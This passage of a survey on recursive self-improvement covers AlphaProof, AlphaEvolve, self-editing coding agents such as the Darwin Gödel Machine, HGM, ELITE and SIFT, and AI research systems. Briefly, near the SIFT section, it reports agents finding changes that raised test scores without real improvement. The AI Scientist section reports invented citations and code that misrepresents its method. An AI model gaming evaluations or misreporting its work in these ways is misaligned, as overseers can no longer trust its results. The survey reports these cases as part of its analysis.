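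The training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

| Computing per problem | High-school competitions (%) | Past International Olympiads (%) | Putnam undergraduate competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
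| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another prover from 2025, had solved 5.3 percent of the same Putnam problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. It took two to three days to solve each one. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

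AlphaProof can prove theorems, but Hubert and colleagues note that it works within a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and that research mathematics would also require it to extend the library. AM could define new concepts, though it could not prove anything.

### Solvers that make their own problems

In the "extra training" in the table, a model writes the practice problems. OOPS couldn't do this, so Schmidhuber had to choose the easier tasks that led it to the Towers of Hanoi. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps in the proof. It can write hundreds of thousands of variants for one problem. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original together. People contributed 791 examples of useful variants.

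The translator improved through its own training loop, based on a 2022 method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and then tries again. STaR is close to expert iteration but uses repeated attempts instead of a tree search.

In AlphaProof's version, Gemini wrote Lean translations of problems that experts had already translated correctly. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the expert's. If it succeeded, Gemini's translation and the reasoning behind it became training data. The collection grew from about 7,000 examples to 70,000, and the team used the improved translator to retranslate the original problems.

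This gives AlphaProof a second way to improve itself. A stronger prover can confirm more translations, which improves the translator, and a better translator supplies better problems for the prover to learn from. The experts' statements and Lean remained fixed. The final translator correctly translated 60 percent of a sample of olympiad problems on the first attempt.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further and has one language model both propose the problems and solve them. The problems are about short programs. Take, as a made-up example, a program that sorts a list and drops the largest number, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2]. It can give rise to three kinds of task:

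- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [2, 1, 9] is also correct.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

To create deduction and abduction tasks, the model sees some earlier tasks and proposes a new program with an input. The system runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. This run also produces the correct output. To create induction tasks, the model takes an existing program and proposes inputs and a description, and the system computes the outputs. The model then tries to solve the tasks and learns from its results.

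No person has to write a task or an answer. The "zero" in the title applies only to this stage, because the loop starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of human text.

A model that sets its own problems could easily set useless ones. It learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. The useful tasks are of intermediate difficulty, which AlphaProof's matchmaker also selects for, and which tasks qualify changes as the solver improves. The interpreter can check whether an answer is right but not whether the task was worth learning, so a model could become very good at small, unusual programs that nobody needs.

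### Where the gains run out

A system that trains on its own solutions can stop improving for two reasons. Its search may stop finding better answers than the network gives by itself, or the problems may all become too easy or remain too hard. By the end of AlphaProof's training, only a fraction of its 80 million statements remained undecided. More rounds on the same collection would have added little, although new problems could have restarted the gains.

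The table also shows how much computing further gains require. On past International Olympiads, going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computing by 360 and added 10.5 percentage points. The next row used 100 times as much computing as that and added 10.2 points, and the last used 10 times as much again and added 4.4. Each tenfold increase therefore added about four to five points, with or without extra training. The Putnam results are less regular, and the last tenfold increase there added more than 10 points.

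All these systems have an evaluator outside the model. Without one, a model can judge its own answers, for example by solving a problem many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Hubert and colleagues mention a method that trains language models on answers chosen this way.

Suppose a model answers "12" in 40 of 100 attempts and "15" in 30, with the rest scattered. Training on the most common answer makes the model answer "12" more often in the next round. This makes it more reliable without any outside help if 12 is correct, but reinforces its mistake if the correct answer is 15. Voting can therefore only help with problems where the most common answer is already right. A proof checker would pick out the correct answer even if it came up once in a thousand attempts.

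Researchers disagree about whether training on a model's own solutions gives it new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The model has to find each solution once before it can learn from it, which supports the second view. If training raises its success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 attempts to one in two, the model appears to have gained a new ability when it is allowed one attempt, but hardly appears to have changed when it is allowed 10,000.

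Several rounds of training can enable a model to solve problems that it would almost never have solved at the start. If a problem needs two ideas, and the model produces each of them once in 1,000 attempts, it would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. After training on easier problems that need only one of the ideas, it might produce each idea half the time and solve the hard problem in one attempt out of four, even though the training data contained no solution to it. In principle the original model could also have found a solution given enough attempts, but the same is true of Levin's universal search, which tries every possible program.

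One can test whether training adds new abilities by giving the untrained model much more search. AlphaProof's results suggest that it does. At the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach this level even with vastly more search. AlphaProof had 80 million problems and a tree search, so the result may not carry over to language models that train on a few thousand of their own answers.

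### Optimisers that train themselves

In all this work, people designed the procedure that uses solutions to improve the network. An important part of that procedure is the optimiser, the rule for changing the parameters at each training step. For every parameter, the computer works out in which direction a small change would reduce the error. The optimiser then sets the size of the change, usually taking earlier steps into account. Most researchers use optimisers designed by hand, such as Adam.

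A learned optimiser replaces the rule for updating a network's parameters with another network. This second network has parameters too, and at first a hand-designed optimiser trained them. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes a learned optimiser that was trained on many varied training tasks, because earlier ones had worked poorly on unfamiliar problems. As a final test, this optimiser trained new learned optimisers from scratch, which the paper compares to a compiler compiling itself.

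Unlike self-compilation, which brings no gain after the second round, training is a search that usually stops after a set number of steps. A better optimiser gets further in those steps, so each generation can produce one better than itself.

*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz et al., 2021) removed the hand-designed optimiser from the process. It started with a population of learned optimisers with random parameters and used them to train themselves. Population-based training guided this by comparing the optimisers as they trained, dropping poor ones and continuing with altered copies of good ones. Progress was slow at first because random optimisers are bad at training other optimisers. As the optimisers improved, they also got better at improving themselves, and progress sped up.

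Using a learned optimiser to train optimisers is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and a much clearer case than anything in EURISKO's record. The main task and the improvement task are the same kind of work, so an optimiser that is better at training networks is also better at training optimisers. In GPS, by contrast, the differences used for logic didn't help the program look for better differences.

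Positive feedback of this kind need not last. Suppose an optimiser has reached 1 percent of the best performance its design allows, and each round's gain is proportional both to its current performance and to the room left to improve. Its performance over successive rounds could then be 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72, 92 and 99 percent. It nearly doubles in each of the first few rounds, and someone who saw only those might expect runaway growth. People had fixed the form of the optimisers, the training tasks and the selection procedure, so a ceiling of some kind seems likely.

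### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, can work on almost any part of the training machinery, as long as that part is code and a program can score it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The loop then runs by itself:

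1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with some other good ones as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background material.
3. A language model proposes edits, each stating which lines to replace and with what.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluation, starting with small, quick tests so that it can discard bad programs early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

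AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one for many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

Lenat had to split EURISKO's rules into three-line pieces before changes to them made sense. AlphaEvolve changes programs of several hundred lines, because its language model was trained on enough code to propose edits that fit together. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of proposals and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals and gets better results with a stronger model, so its own search improves if it helps produce a better Gemini.

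On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. For many of these problems, it evolved search heuristics instead of solutions. Each heuristic had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. This often produced a sequence of heuristics in which early ones made large gains from a poor start and later ones made fine adjustments. EURISKO was similarly meant to find heuristics, but AlphaEvolve's were specific to one problem and did not become part of AlphaEvolve itself.

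AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that this made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, confirms that the 1 percent is a saving on the whole training process.

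### What one percent is worth

If the kernel does 23 percent more work per second, it takes about 19 percent less time. For that to save 1 percent of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore shorten training by only about 5 percent, so AlphaEvolve has to speed up other parts of the code to save more.

Suppose training one generation of Gemini takes 100 days (a made-up figure) and the size of the model stays the same. If AlphaEvolve finds the 1 percent saving only once, every later generation takes 99 days. If it finds another 1 percent for each generation, the savings compound. If faster training also led to better models, those models might find larger savings. The last column assumes that the percentage saved rises in proportion to the speed of training, so training twice as fast would make the next saving 2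 percent.

| Generation | Found once (days) | 1% each generation (days) | With feedback (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 99 | 90.4 | 90 |
| 20 | 99 | 81.8 | 80 |
| 50 | 99 | 60.5 | 50 |

If each generation cuts training time by 1 percent, halving it takes 69 generations, or 50 with this rather generous feedback. For the first 20 generations, the feedback makes hardly any difference. Savings of this size would be worth a lot of money to Google but would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

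The time engineers save may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If three weeks became three days, a team could optimise seven kernels in the time it used to spend on one. That speeds up the work of optimising kernels, whereas the 1 percent gain only speeds up training. Faster optimisation will help less once the kernels that take up the most time are done.

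AlphaEvolve also found a simpler circuit for a future TPU, and a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. If training received a proportional share of that capacity, the scheduling rule and the faster kernel would together allow about 1.7 percent more training on the same machines.

### A year later

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had taken people months. The announcement gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it isn't known whether AlphaEvolve has cut it by another 1 percent.

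Customers reported larger gains. The payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made training and running its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. The likely reason is that Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's code heavily, while other companies' code had more room for improvement. If so, the large first gain at Klarna is a poor guide to what a second attempt would bring. (AlphaEvolve has also reached the parcel firm's main task: it improved the routes of the logistics company FM Logistic by 10.4 percent.)

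Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source example that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks and did well with freely available models. This suggests that the loop, with a reasonably good model, accounts for much of AlphaEvolve's success. But five of nine is a modest margin, and the comparison relies on published scores because outsiders couldn't run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions.

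People still write the evaluation function, which can take far longer than running the search. In mathematics it may be a few lines of code that check a construction and return its size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They discovered many requirements only after the first results had violated them.

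## Coding agents that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

AlphaEvolve slightly shortened the training of its own language model, but it could benefit only once the next Gemini model was available. A coding agent can use an improvement to itself almost immediately. It consists of a trained language model, called the base model, and a program around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results and determines when the work is finished.

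Coding agents suit self-improvement because their scaffolds are ordinary software, and their main task is changing software. An agent that gets better at repairing other people's programs should also get better at editing its own scaffold. The learned optimisers that trained themselves had the same advantage.

Improving its own code differs somewhat from fixing a bug that someone has reported to the agent. The person reporting a bug describes it, and tests can confirm that it is gone. Nobody describes the agent's own weaknesses to it, so it also needs a way to decide which changes are worth making.

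### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program I that they called an improver. It takes a program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model L, and returns a new program I(u, s, L) that should score higher. The first improver prompted the model for several better versions of s and returned the one with the highest score.

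An improver is a program too, so it can be its own input, provided there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues gave each improver the average score of the programs it produced on a set of tasks. They wrote this score as û, and each round applied the current improver to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the main test, a program had to infer a hidden rule from labeled strings of bits, some with wrong labels, and then label new strings correctly. Guessing would get half of them right. The rule might be, for example, to check whether positions 2, 5 and 9 of a ten-bit string contain an odd number of ones.

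With GPT-4 as the base model, the average score on new data rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search methods such as keeping several good solutions and improving each, or trying bold changes early and cautious ones later. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other tasks. It raised the success rate from 21 to 75 percent on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

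With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 12 percent of runs gained at least 3 percent. Scores also fell with Mixtral, a model with freely available weights, but more slowly, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless.

An improver can be acceptable on its tasks and still be bad at improving itself. One strategy GPT-3.5 generated was to replace pieces of text at random, with a low probability for each line. If each line has a 2 percent chance of damage, a ten-line solution survives intact 82 percent of the time, but a 60-line improver only 30 percent. The damaged improver then carries out the next round, so mistakes can compound just as gains can.

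Zelikman and colleagues did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed. They also did not think its scaffolds were better than ones experts wrote by hand.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

STOP kept one improver at a time and tested it on small puzzles. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent and kept an archive of its versions. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required a proof before each change, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) only requires tests.

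The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed or overwrote files, always whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept it simple on purpose so that improvements would be easy to see. The DGM then repeated these steps until it had made 80 new agents:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, with a preference for agents that score well and have few working children.
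2. **Find a weakness.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, as if reporting an issue to a programmer.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a longer test.
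5. **Keep.** Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight in the first step is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent with a score of 50 percent and four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One with a score of 30 percent and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. Choosing weaker agents can lead to better ones later. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run had scored below their own parents.

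Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects that people had screened to remove unsolvable tasks, and on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The DGM's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. Its best agents were comparable to the leading open-source agent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, they scored well above Aider, an agent that people had developed for over a year.

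Many of the changes were simple. The DGM changed its code so that it could view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one.

### Whether the gains carry over

A new scaffold might help only the base model it evolved with. Zhang and colleagues therefore put other models into the starting scaffold and the best evolved one:

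| Benchmark | Base model | Starting scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used for testing in the run) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

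On SWE-bench, the gains carried over well to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold but much better in the evolved one, so the starting scaffold's crude tools had probably limited it. On Polyglot, both Claude models gained only about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues also count the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the evolved scaffold may mainly have corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

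The best scaffold from the SWE-bench run also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 percent. The gain was smaller for the best scaffold from the Polyglot run on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350. Zhang and colleagues argue that important methods have often been expensive at first, that expert programmers are expensive too, and that better models and cheaper computing will lower the cost.

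### The test with a fixed improver

To test whether the DGM got better at improving itself, which higher scores don't show, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent made every edit. The agents it produced could get better at the benchmark tasks, but they were never used to edit later agents.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) | Children able to edit code, SWE-bench (%) |
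|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0 | 14.0 | |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | |

This comes close to giving the original solver and the improved one the same improvement task. The fixed improver produced about three fifths of the gains, 19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot. Letting improved agents do the editing added the rest. The last column is more direct evidence because it measures the editing itself. About half of the full DGM's children still worked, compared with a third when the starting agent made every edit.

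The result has some weaknesses. Ten points on Polyglot are only five tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs on that benchmark only for the full DGM, which averaged 40.7 percent over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full DGM also cost more than twice as much as the version with the fixed improver, so the comparison controls for the number of edits but not for cost.

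The Polyglot result is also odd because the evolved scaffold hardly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own score, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing in that run. Perhaps the exercises don't test the skills an agent needs to edit itself. Most of them involve writing one file from scratch, whereas an agent that edits itself has to change existing code without breaking the rest.

Even if the whole difference is real, it may come from a single lasting advantage. The starting agent had to rewrite an entire file to change one line. An agent that can replace just that line will do better in every later round, but this doesn't make each successor better than the last. Zhang and colleagues could test whether the agents kept getting better at making improvements by freezing those from rounds 20, 40 and 60 and using each as a fixed improver. If the agent from round 60 found no more improvements than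 the one from round 20, that ability would have stopped growing early in the run.

The archive made a larger difference than the improved editors. Without it, an agent that damaged its own code had to use that code to make the next edit, and the run gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

An archive may not always beat building on the best agent so far. SICA, another coding agent from 2025 that edited its own code, built on its best agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites its result as a rise from 17 to 53 percent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. That is as good as the DGM's result, but the two systems solved different tasks.

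### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM chooses parents mainly by their own scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes well is also good at improving its own code. This assumption can fail because an agent might score well through a clever trick in code so tangled that most attempts to edit it go wrong.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, scores an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 27 and its two children solve 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rank A higher because A itself solves more tasks than B. The HGM would rank B higher because B's clade has 93 successes out of 180, compared with 70 out of 180 for A's.

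It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. The agent with the highest number becomes the next parent, so the clade with the best record isn't always chosen. The average draw is (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts), which is 39 percent for A and 52 percent for B. For an agent with no results, every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a new agent has a fair chance of being chosen.

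According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a theorem presented with the HGM shows that, under some assumptions, a machine with access to the true potential of every clade could simulate the Gödel machine. A real HGM has only a few test results per agent, and a new agent has no descendants whose results it could use.

In practice, the method saves computing time. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) compares results on Polyglot with a small Qwen model. The starting agent scored 20.0 percent, the DGM 27.1 percent and the HGM 30.5 percent. The HGM used 347 hours of processor time, and the DGM used more than 2,000.

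Darzi and colleagues tested the HGM's way of choosing parents on tasks that had played no part in the search, with twelve runs per setting. They also tested the best of 96 edits that were at most two generations away from the starting agent:

| Base model and benchmark | Start (%) | Best early edit (%) | HGM selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 24.2 | 25.7 |
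| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 |

The gains, between about four and seven points, are much smaller than those in the DGM's main runs. The best early edit alone provided between 41 and 67 percent of each gain. This agrees fairly well with the result for the DGM's fixed improver, which achieved about three fifths of the total. A long chain of improvements helps, but trying many changes to the first agent can produce a large part of the same benefit.

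### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

A DGM agent can change its tools and workflow, but not the archive, the rules for choosing parents or the step in which o1 looks for weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to make the search itself editable.

Other systems can edit more of the improvement procedure. Gödel Agent, from 2024, changes its own code while running, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it at the start of the line of work that led to the DGM and the HGM. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang and others, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program and can edit both. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this improved performance in several domains.

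Such a design matters most outside programming. An agent whose main task was reviewing scientific papers, for example, could become an excellent reviewer without getting any better at editing code, so its improvement procedure would need separate improvements. But changes to that procedure take longer to judge, as Lenat found with EURISKO's rules about rules, because their value can be seen only in the later agents they help produce.

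### Improvement without benchmark tasks

All these systems spend most of their time and money on tests. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could improve itself without solving any benchmark tasks along the way. Several of them had also worked on the HGM. Their method, ELITE, dates from November 2026 and combines changes instead of choosing between agents:

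1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements.
2. The system implements each one separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Fixed checks discard any version that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files it shouldn't.
4. The model reads the remaining versions and looks for changes that complement each other, overlap, conflict, or are incomplete or needlessly complicated.
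5. It writes a compatible selection of them into the parent's code as a single new agent.
6. Stricter checks run the new agent through a few simple scenarios. If it fails, the parent stays for the next round.

In one round, a version with better error reporting detected failed commands but timed out when a command produced a lot of output. Another version could read 100,000 lines of output but didn't report failures. The agent that combined them could report failures and read long output.

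Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The DGM and the HGM used these tasks to guide their search. ELITE saw them only in the final test. Afterwards, all three faced 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. These are averages of three runs with the base model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Hours | Cost |
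|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |
| ELITE without the checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 | | |

On SWE-bench Pro, where one task is worth 1.7 points, the three methods were within two tasks of each other. On the other benchmarks, only ELITE clearly improved on the starting agent. The gains of the two Gödel machines seem to have been specific to the 60 tasks they practised on.

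This conflicts with the DGM's earlier success in moving from SWE-bench to Polyglot. The new comparison used a different base model and let the DGM search less. The rates that Ren and colleagues report imply that it made about 25 edits instead of 80. The results were also less clear-cut with another base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both Gödel machines gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, and the HGM gained eight on Polyglot.

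Ren and colleagues also tested a variant of ELITE that measured all seven versions on 30 tasks and kept the best. It reached 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, higher than any of the others, but only 62.0 percent on Polyglot, below the starting agent. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the other results.

Without the fixed checks, the agent ended up no better than at the start on SWE-bench Pro and much worse elsewhere. ELITE therefore still needs an evaluator. Its checks, like GCC's comparison of successive compilers, can detect that something is broken but not whether the new version is better. That judgement comes from the base model, which has learned from human code what good software looks like.

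### A cheaper judge

Fu and colleagues took a middle way in SIFT, which still runs tests but uses a language model to decide which agents deserve them. The model reads the complete code of two agents and picks the one it expects to do better. After several such comparisons, SIFT gives each agent i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the formula

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

fits the results as well as possible. An agent with three times the strength of another should win three comparisons out of four. SIFT combines the ranking by strength with the test scores to choose the next parent, and it can start editing a promising agent before its tests are finished.

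Writing a new version costs about 12 cents, ten comparisons cost 44 cents, and a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. With o3-mini and the DGM's starting scaffold, SIFT reached 35.1 percent on Polyglot, compared with 30.7 percent for the DGM. Three more runs scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. Fu and colleagues give the cost of the first run as $87 in one place and $150 in another.

Without the judge, SIFT scored 29.8 percent, so the judge may have added about five points. Because the judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than o3-mini, part of the improvement came from outside the agent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement isn't purely self-judged.

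These prices can't be compared directly with the DGM's $22,000, which was for SWE-bench with an expensive model. Ren and colleagues ran the DGM on similar tasks for $45, or about 6 cents per task attempted, compared with almost $6 in 2025. Most of the saving since then has therefore come from cheaper models and shorter searches, with a smaller part from better search methods. Darzi and colleagues tried an even simpler filter, a formula that predicts the value of an edit from its text. It did slightly better than the HGM's selection in all four of their comparisons, but the difference could have been chance in the only one with a reported margin of error.

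In SIFT's search on TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the highest-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. On the full benchmark, averaged over three tests, it solved 28.1 percent of tasks and the starting agent solved 29.2 percent. Luck can easily produce a top score like the one in the search, because if 20 agents each had a 29 percent chance of solving each task, the best of them would typically solve about 20 out of 50.

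The judge preferred an agent that had solved 18 tasks in the search and scored 36.7 percent on the full benchmark. The judge had found from the code alone that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default, which a test score could not have shown.

In some of these experiments, the search also found changes that raised the score without improving the agent, as happened with EURISKO's H59. This is a reason to deny the agent access to the tests.

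### How long the gains last

Ren and colleagues tested the successive agents from one ELITE run after it had finished. The first successful update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Four more updates together added only five points, or three tasks, and two of them made the agent worse.

In the first update, nearly any sensible repair to the starting agent gave most of the gain. Six of the seven versions in that round scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent, while the other fell to 3.3 percent. If an agent can't read long output or tell when a command has failed, fixing that helps a great deal, but the gain is available only once.

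A second run started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. It solved 43 of the 60 tasks at the start, 44 after the first successful update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth, leaving 10 unsolved. In this run, the first update did not bring the largest gain. A single run of this length isn't enough to tell whether the score was still rising slowly or starting to plateau.

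Ren and colleagues expect that once an agent has fixed the obvious faults in its code, further progress will depend on harder problems, and they call for longer runs. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the DGM would have kept improving. Gains tapered off quickly in their version with a fixed improver, while the full DGM was still finding better agents later in its run.

The base model was part of the fixed core in all these experiments. A better scaffold lets the model see more of its results, try again and choose between attempts, but the model still has to come up with the solutions. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, Qwen-3.7-Plus reached at most 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, after a search that attempted 820 tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 60.0 percent before any self-improvement.

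The base model also does the editing, so it limits how good the next scaffold can be. In STOP, for example, GPT-3.5 had made its improver worse. Zhang and colleagues want a future DGM to rewrite the script that trains its base model. They left this out because training such a model takes so much computing. Testing a new training script once could take far more computing than testing a new scaffold once, and the agent would need ideas about machine learning as well as skill at editing code.

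## Language models as AI researchers, 2024 to 2026

The coding agents that edited their own scaffolds could not change the base model. Base models are developed at AI laboratories, where staff choose research questions, write training code, run experiments and argue over the results. Since 2024, language models have done a growing part of that work. The task of improving the solver then includes all of AI research, and because the solver works alongside many people, it is hard to tell how much of a gain is due to the solver.

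### A system that writes whole papers

The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI with several universities, is meant to automate every stage of a research project. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the system reads existing papers on a topic and proposes a question. It writes and runs code for several lines of experiment at once, analyses the data, and produces a complete manuscript, using a model that can read images to check the figures. An automated reviewer then grades the paper. The first version needed code templates written by people, but the second can start from a broad research direction.

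Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper got an average score of 6.33, above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two scored below it, and none of the three was close to the standard of the main conference. The developers had picked the most promising work at each stage, so one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed without that selection.

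The automated reviewer combines five judgements by language models. It predicted the conference's real decisions with 69 percent accuracy, weighted so that guessing would score 50 percent, and human reviewers agree with each other about as often. It gives higher scores to papers written by newer base models. A reviewer like this can be good enough to compare averages over many papers but still be a poor evaluator for a self-improvement loop, because the loop would exploit whatever the reviewer overlooks, as H59 exploited EURISKO's worth values. The AI Scientist's common faults include invented citations and code that doesn't implement the stated method, and a reviewer could easily miss the second.

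### Who does what in a laboratory

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, divided the work of researchers and engineers at the leading laboratories into 62 tasks and rated how much of each AI typically does. The scale runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, where AI works with no person in the loop. Globaia, a website that charts these data, notes that Epoch calls the ratings best guesses. Combined with what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work, they suggest roughly this division of labour:

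| Stage | What language models did in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions and allocating computing power | Helped people think; people decided |
| Designing experiments | Proposed and designed them once people had set a goal |
| Writing and reviewing code | Did most of it under supervision |
| Launching and monitoring runs | Did much of it under supervision |
| Judging results | Analysed data; people decided what to trust and what to release |

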